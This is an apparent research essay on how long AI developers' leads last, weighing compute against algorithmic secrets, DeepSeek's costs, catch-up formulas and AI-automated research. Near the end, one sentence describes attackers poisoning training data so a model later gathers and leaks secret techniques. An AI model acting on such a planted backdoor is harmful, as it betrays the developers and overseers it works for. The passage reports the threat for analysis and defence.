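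Developers train agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, in "environments", such as a copy of a software project with tests that score the model's changes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including these environments, but gives no separate figure for them. A rival can distil the finished agent from its answers, but it doesn't get the environments, so it has to build or buy its own to continue with reinforcement learning. Chip restrictions do little to stop that, and a rival with cheaper skilled labour might even have an advantage.

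Inference, or running finished models, is the least protected by secrecy, but it still favours the company with more chips because a rival can match a model and lack the compute to serve its customers. In 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated that compute for the largest worthwhile deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost 20% as much as developing the model, with a 90% range from 10% to 68%. That estimate predates ChatGPT and models that write out long reasoning, so the share is probably much higher now.

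### The compute needed to find an advance

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to know whether limits on chips would stop people finding better techniques. He listed 36 pretraining advances used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the compute for every model trained in the original paper and worked out how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

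Most of the advances took little total compute to develop. A quarter needed almost none, because they do exactly the same mathematics faster and need only a short test. Some of those tests still required a lot of hardware. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading one model over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100 chips, though only briefly.

Barnett estimated that half of the 36 would have been possible within the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and half would have been possible on eight H100s. He concluded that American export controls alone are unlikely to slow China's rate of discovery.

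Future advances may need more compute to develop. Excluding advances that needed almost no calculation, the compute used to develop each new one has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% range from 1.9 to 3.4. If that continues, the median advance of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, almost a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

Barnett counted only the successful experiments that researchers published. He left out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His figures are therefore too low for a company that has to discover a technique itself, but they are a fair guide for one that has read the paper and wants to check that the method works. He also excluded post-training, which he thinks has needed less compute so far. That may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

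### Advances that pay off only at scale

A rival may confirm a technique on eight chips and still gain little from it without thousands. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call an advance "compute-dependent" if most of its benefit appears in large models, and "compute-independent" if it helps at every size. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

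**compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs for the same result**

A gain of 2 means that the new method gets the same result with half the compute. The team estimated gains from published results, then trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, for 50,000 steps per run. They counted how many steps a modified model needed to predict text as well as the unmodified one did at the end. If the modified model never got that far, they took its best result and counted how many steps the unmodified one had needed to reach it.

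| Change to the model | Classification | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights | Gain estimated from published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings, a way to encode word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| Layer normalization, which keeps numbers in a stable range | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 | not given |
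| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model answers | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 | about 1 |
| Sparse attention, which looks at only some earlier words | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 | 4.8 to 7 |

Sanderson and colleagues read the results as support for their classification, but the results support it only partly. The compute-dependent changes improved with model size, yet neither beat the ordinary model, so the runs never reached the scale at which these changes should help. The gain from the three supposedly compute-independent changes almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size. Both models were tiny, and the team stopped at a twelfth of the 600,000 steps that full training would need.

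In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small transformer, most proved to be worth less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. A rival that copies five improvements should therefore expect much less than the product of the five advertised gains.

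The team then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extended to the amount of compute that was typical of notable models in 2023, the measurements account for a total gain of 3,360:

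- 352 from moving to transformers
- 3.7 from dividing compute better between a model's size and its training data
- about 2.6 from everything else

The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured the companies with the most compute.

The factor of 3.7 is a rough estimate of what a real secret was worth, since OpenAI and Anthropic had the better rule before Google DeepMind published it. At the average historical pace, a gain of 3.7 equals about 15 months of algorithmic progress. This estimate applies to a company training at the scale of a typical notable model of 2023 and still using the old rule, though Gundlach and colleagues say it is unclear which rule many developers were using. The gain grows with scale, so it would have been higher for the largest runs and almost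 nothing for a university group with a small model.

These large figures depend on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above about 10¹⁸ FLOP but extended their results to 10²³, as Epoch AI pointed out in its newsletter post. Researchers also disagree about individual techniques. A mixture of experts uses only part of the network for each word. Gundlach and colleagues take its gain as 2 at any scale, while Sanderson and colleagues put it at 7 to 11 and call it compute-dependent. They got the 11 by dividing the chip-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B by those for DeepSeek's V3, which attributes DeepSeek's whole efficiency advantage over Meta to this one technique.

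A leader that copies an efficient follower may also have to redo some of the engineering to use its methods at a larger scale. According to notes from a closed-door meeting hosted by a Chinese venture-capital firm in January 2025, quoted in Second Thoughts, methods that save money on 2,000 chips may not work on 10,000, where keeping the system stable matters more.

### How fast the price of a result falls

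*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed result halves about every eight months, based on more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, efficiency improves 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to three. The 95% range is five to 14 months, or 5.3 to 1.8 times a year.

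If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a result that costs $100 million today would cost about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this rate with Amodei's guess of about four times a year and an estimate of about three times a year based on the falling price of open models.

Followers may save much more training compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that did so. The median line shows the requirement falling by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgment, gives a factor of about 60.

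| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | Cost after 4 months | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, rounded | $69 million | $33 million | $11 million |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's newsletter | $46 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | $40 million | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | $26 million | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

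The bottom right-hand figure is hard to believe, and MIRI's author does not expect that pace to continue. He predicts a gain of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues studied pretraining, while MIRI's figures also include post-training, which made models much better at reasoning in those years. MIRI also followed only the most efficient model at each level. That is the right comparison for a follower but a poor measure of how fast the frontier moves. A developer that trains hard for public benchmarks will also look efficient.

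The data are thin either way. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that fitting trend lines to a handful of models has sometimes produced absurd results, such as a gain of 30,000 times a year. The newsletter gives a best guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

Comparing two models can produce a high estimate of efficiency gains. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that Anthropic used 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 with about an eighth as much compute. Nine months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, an updated V3 scored 6.5 points higher on the ECI. That implies an efficiency gain of at least 15-fold a year, close to MIRI's median.

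Some of a follower's efficiency comes from learning from the leader's models. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train, but the larger model had to be trained first. DeepSeek-V3 may have gained something similar from the OpenAI answers in its web data. A fall in the compute needed to repeat a result is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to reach it first.

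### Why cheaper training also helps the leader

Falling costs seem to favour small developers, but a leader can use the same savings. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the relationship between money and results with two functions:

**performance = fₐ(fₕ(money spent on training))**

Here fₕ is the amount of compute the money buys, and fₐ is the performance a developer's algorithms get from that compute. Both improve over time. An "access effect" lets more developers reach a given performance, and a "performance effect" lets each developer reach higher performance for the same money.

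Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run, a follower spends $10 million, and the algorithms both use become three times as efficient each year. After a year, the follower's $10 million does what $30 million did before, and the leader's $100 million does what $300 million did. The follower needs 2.1 years to reach the leader's original level. By then the leader still has ten times as much effective compute, so it is first to reach every new capability that depends on scale.

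A formula shows how the two kinds of lead combine. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's compute and its techniques are T years ahead. Algorithms become g times as efficient each year, and both companies increase their compute k times a year. The leader's model today represents some amount of effective compute. The follower has 1/R of the chips and uses methods that are worse by a factor of g to the power T, but its effective compute grows g × k times a year. It reaches the leader's present level after L years, when (g × k) to the power L equals R × g to the power T. Taking logarithms gives:

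**L = (ln R + T × ln g) ÷ ln(g × k)**

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. With that value for k and no lead in technique, the follower's lag in months is:

| Leader's advantage in compute | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 20 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 16 times | 13.3 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
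| 100 times | 22.0 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

A six-month lead in technique adds 2.6 months to the lag if algorithms improve threefold a year, and 3.7 months if they improve tenfold. The increase is less than six months because the follower's compute keeps growing while it waits for the technique. The formula assumes that techniques help equally at every scale, so the lag will be longer if many of them work best in very large models.

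According to Pilz and colleagues, in practice leaders can also afford larger teams, increase their spending faster than others, and increasingly keep their advances private, so those advances spread only through leaks or parallel discovery. A follower that publishes its advances can also help the leader. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. Those laboratories had more chips, so they could use the improvements to train larger models.

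The leader loses its advantage when more performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, better algorithms could only help others catch up. Scores on a mathematics exam are also capped, at 100%, so a leader's advantage will disappear there sooner than in open-ended research.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

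DeepSeek is a good test because both sides of the argument have claimed it. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million for V3, at an assumed rental price of $2 for an hour on one H800 chip:

| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
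| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's figure for the V3 training run itself is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's design, within about 10% of DeepSeek's number. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour.

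But the report excludes earlier research and the experiments that led to V3's design. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, at least 90 times the price of the final run. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate, and that it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips, including some 10,000 H800s, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that started it. These are a consultancy's estimates, and DeepSeek has not published its own accounts.

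The $500 million and the $5.6 million measure different things. DeepSeek used its hardware for several models, for research and for serving customers, and High-Flyer used it for trading. V3's final run took only about 3% of the hours that 10,000 H800s provide in a year. Repeating V3 from the published report would take about 2,000 H800s for two months, along with good engineers and data. Inventing the next V3 would take a large stock of chips to run many experiments, most of which would fail.

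Press comparisons often mixed these costs together. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported R1's cost alongside Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training foundation models had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. R1's figure leaves out its base model, V3, so it is fairer to compare V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, a slightly older model that performed no better. Training Llama took Meta 30.8 million GPU hours, 11 times DeepSeek's total for V3, and Meta's H100s are better chips than the ones DeepSeek used.

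DeepSeek's efficiency was therefore real, but it does not show that compute had stopped mattering. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money.

### What held back copies of GPT-3

Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle to building models similar to GPT-3, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. Data and ideas were not serious obstacles, because data cost much less than compute and OpenAI and others had published most of the ideas.

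| Estimate | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B, Meta's copy (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's two years earlier. Meta's newer chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, which would explain most of the difference. Meta copied GPT-3's design instead of improving it, so it is a coincidence that the fall of 2.7 times a year is close to the average rate for better algorithms. Cottier calculated that Meta could have cut the cost by a further factor of three with DeepMind's better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data.

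Compute and expertise can partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that someone with about $2 million to spend on compute could copy GPT-3 only with staff and hardware like those at the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough, because the larger budget would allow for more mistakes. Even so, Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or state laboratory had built such a model alone in the two years after GPT-3.

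An announcement helped DeepMind and Google most, because all they lacked was the knowledge that such a model was worth building. It helped EleutherAI much less, because EleutherAI knew what to build but could not afford to build it. Keeping an idea secret therefore protects the leader mainly against the strongest rivals, while the price of chips is the greater protection against the rest.

### The compute gap going into 2026

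Epoch AI's estimates up to December 2025 show how unequal spending had become. The scores come from the same edition of the data and differ slightly from those in later editions.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Kimi K2 Thinking | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 119 times | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 16 times | 150.0 |
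| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 145.1 |

Epoch AI calls the two American figures speculative. If they are roughly right, compute was a poor predictor of capability. xAI used over seven times as much as OpenAI and scored lower, and Moonshot came within about five points of GPT-5 with a sixteenth of the compute.

According to the formula, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should be 13 months behind if algorithms improve threefold a year, and nine months behind if they improve tenfold. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-5, after eight months. At the faster rate, the compute gap alone could explain that lag, without any lead in technique. But the estimates end before GLM-5.1's release, and Z.ai may have used much more compute than Moonshot had. If it used a quarter of GPT-5's compute, an eight-month lag would leave room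 for a lead in technique of several months, even at the faster rate. Distillation could also have shortened the lag and hidden a longer lead.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how far export controls set developers back. Each doubling of the compute gap adds about three months to a follower's lag if algorithms improve three times a year, and about two months if they improve ten times a year. On these assumptions, a chip restriction that halved Chinese developers' training compute would put them two or three months further behind for as long as the compute gap stayed the same. The effect could be larger for products that need many chips to run, because a developer short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving its customers.

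## Would a private lead last longer if AI systems did the research?

The formula that converts a compute gap into a lag assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at both companies. That may stop being true once developers use their own unreleased models for research, because the company with the best model could then improve its methods fastest. The case for expecting longer private leads has four premises:

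1. An internal model speeds up its developer's research before rivals have anything as good.
2. A lead of the same number of months then covers more progress.
3. A leader that feels safe has less reason to release its models, so rivals learn less from them.
4. AI systems take over work that people used to do, so fewer people know each technique and can leak it.

### What a four-month lead would be worth

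If the leader is four months ahead and both companies now do research three times as fast as before, the lead equals 12 months of progress at the earlier pace.

This example takes the four months as given, but faster research can change them. Suppose the leader is L months ahead when the speed-up begins, and from then on the leader works s times and the rival r times as fast as before. After t months, the gap is L + (s − r) × t months of earlier progress. The rival covers r of those in each calendar month, so:

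**lead in calendar months = (L + (s − r) × t) ÷ r**

The table starts from a four-month lead and shows the position a year later.

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Gap in months of earlier progress | Lead in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 4 | 4 |
| 3 times | 3 times, from the same day | 4 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 3 times, starting 4 months later | 12 | 4 |
| 3 times | 2 times, from the same day | 16 | 8 |
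| 3 times | Unchanged | 28 | 28 |

If both companies speed up on the same day, for instance because they use the same coding tools, the lead shrinks to about six weeks. The 12-month figure applies only if the rival speeds up four months after the leader, when its own models become good enough. The rival is then still four months behind, but more progress happens in each of those months. If the pace doubled every four months, a rival following the same path four months behind would, after a year, trail by as much progress as took 23 months at the original pace.

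If AI research speeds up both developers, the lead in calendar months shrinks at first, then grows only if the leader's speed-up is larger than the rival's. For example, if the leader works at three times the old pace and the rival at twice, a four-month lead drops to two months and takes four months to recover.

### How much faster research went in 2026

The leading developers' own measures of AI's part in their research rose steeply during the year.

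| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| The same, for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | About $1,480 (September) | $2,400 (October) |

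Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic calculated the 26% figure from its internal work records. The figure is the share of work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked without human involvement. This share is a poor measure of research speed. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

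The OpenAI figures come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that agents help much more with some tasks than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models.

Discovering a technique seems to be harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match a training technique from a recent paper they had never seen. The technique has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and the best achieved 15% of the paper's gains. This early result used a single paper for comparison, but it suggests that people still make the discoveries a rival would most want.

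Some evidence supports the first premise, that insiders benefit before anyone else. Willison (2026) noticed that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from about $150 to $600 between late July and late August. He guessed that staff had gained access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September. If he is right, they had the model about five weeks before its release began.

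The pace of model improvement matters more for a lead than the amount of help researchers get. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this pace, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic will cross it when capabilities advance, or seem about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which did not establish a doubling. In early November, it stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

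METR published its own investigation of Anthropic in the same week. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The lower end of the range would not support that conclusion.

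The result surprised some forecasters. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR's evidence for the acceleration includes unreleased models. thezvi writes that public models alone could instead support a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. A company could speed up for months before its products showed it, so estimates of leads based on release dates could miss the change. Comparing the unreleased models with older ones is fair only if METR dated them all in the same way. If a series uses release dates for the older models but dates the last one to internal use two months before its release, 12 months of progress will appear to take ten, an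 apparent speed-up of 1.2 times.

### Could the speed-up feed itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. They follow a loop in which research improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of its three links:

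**loop strength = gain in algorithms from research × gain in capability from algorithms × gain in research from capability**

Each link is the percentage change in one quantity when the previous one rises by 1%. The team sets the first link at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second is about 6.5 if capability is the exponential of the ECI score, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress feeds itself if the product of the links is above 1. With the first two at these values, one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

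The team judged how close Anthropic is using a survey in which the company's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, so the fourfold productivity gain works out to about 9% a point. That puts the loop at about 0.56, just over half the required strength.

A loop this strong can speed research up a lot without accelerating indefinitely. If a company increases its research effort by 1%, its algorithms improve by 1%. That makes its models better, which adds 0.56% to the effort, then another 0.31%, and so on. The total increase in effort comes to about 2.3%. The finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is therefore compatible with METR's doubling.

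The same sum shows how small differences between companies could become large ones. At a loop strength of 0.8, the total is five times the original increase, and at 0.9 it is ten times. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with slightly different technical skill could end up with very different capabilities and power. This is the best argument that leads would widen, because a modest advantage in using AI for research could double the leader's pace relative to a rival's.

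The 9% estimate is shaky. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overstated their gains, which would make the loop weaker than estimated. But the figure is an average since early 2025, and they expect that each point now adds more than it did then. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a short note, METR (2026), and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also cite studies, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, estimating that past software progress would not have accelerated without an extra loop of this kind. So the disagreement is mostly about how much research AI can do.

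### What could slow the leader down

When only part of the work speeds up, the rest limits how fast the whole project can go. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08) = about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI's share took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic.

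Experiments need chips no matter how many agents propose them, and the agents need chips too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The cost of running agents also favours rich companies. At list prices, $2,400 a day for each researcher comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, though OpenAI pays less to run its own models. A rival with equal talent but fewer chips could not get the same speed-up.

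A shortage of training compute could also hold the leader in place while others catch up. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more compute. A leader whose AI researchers improved its algorithms quickly would stop at T², and a rival with the same number of chips would eventually reach the same limit. The real limit is probably less strict, but evidence that many algorithms help most at large scale also suggests that compute limits the gains from better algorithms.

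*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have remarked that agents so far find only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, the gains from automation could fade as these run out. Rivals' agents would probably find the same improvements, so a technique that AI discovered easily may stay private for less time than one that needed an unusual human idea.

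METR found no clear bottleneck or steep fall in returns at Anthropic, according to thezvi, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. That analysis would have helped competitors decide where to spend their own compute. Competitors could learn only that automating research was working from the part Anthropic published.

### Would the leader release less and leak less?

Buck now values a company insider's information at only 2.5 months of foresight, but he thinks the advantage could become much larger near an intelligence explosion. If a company's AI systems gave it a secure lead, it would be under less pressure to release them, and its products would differ more from the models it used for research. He adds that "gossip might dry up". California's SB 53 requires developers to report to a state office every three months on risks from internally deployed models. If research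 moved three times as fast, each report would cover what used to be nine months of progress, and rivals would not necessarily see it.

Selling models also pays for research, so even a secure leader has a reason to release them. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider version of their loop in which better models bring in money that buys more chips and data. A leader that withheld its best models would weaken that part of the loop. But Cunningham and colleagues note that developers still rely more on investors than on sales for much of their spending, so a company with patient investors could wait longer.

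The fourth premise has some support in OpenAI's survey, in which the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. At the invented 0.5% monthly risk of a leak per person, cutting a team of 30 by that share, to 18, would raise the chance that a secret survived ten months from 22% to 41%. But Epoch AI estimates that staff numbers at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

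Agents also create new ways for secrets to leak. In August, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how AI tools can show staff material from projects closed to them, and how attackers can tamper with training data so that a model later gathers and passes on secret techniques. So even if fewer people at a company know a technique, there could be more places to steal it from.

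AI Frontiers argues that automated research also makes internal models far more valuable to thieves. A stolen model that does research would speed up all of a rival's later development, if the rival had the chips to run it.

### Have leads widened so far?

Public results to mid-2026 give little sign that private leads have lengthened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. Under the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer the top company's model to the fourth's 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's 61%. The gap between the best closed and open models, however, had widened from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3%. Votes on everyday answers are also a weak test of research ability, and March was early in the acceleration METR described.

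Mythos Preview is a better test because it looked like the product of faster research. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an article based on Anthropic's ECI measurements, argues that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview's first score on AISI's network attack test at most 65 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, so OpenAI must have been progressing quickly too, at least in hacking.

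The ECI allows a rough check of METR's doubling. The frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year. If Anthropic had doubled that pace in October 2025 and its rivals had not, it would have gained about nine points on them by June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. That model was only 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic had started behind OpenAI, so some of the gain would have closed that gap. To explain the rest of the shortfall, OpenAI must have sped up as well, Anthropic's acceleration must have come later or been smaller, or its strongest models must still have been private.

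Experts were divided before this evidence appeared. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some participants thought automated research could accelerate dramatically, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. CSET's report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, concluded that the possibility of a major strategic surprise justified preparing at once. In late November 2026, AISI's *Technical primer* still described the extent and speed of automation as uncertain and gave reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up.

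METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, and OpenAI's headline figures are about tasks and spending. Outsiders therefore have an estimate of one company's pace but nothing comparable for its closest rivals, and the lead depends on the difference in pace between them. If Anthropic is pulling ahead with models it has not released, outsiders would first see it in the public scores of 2027.
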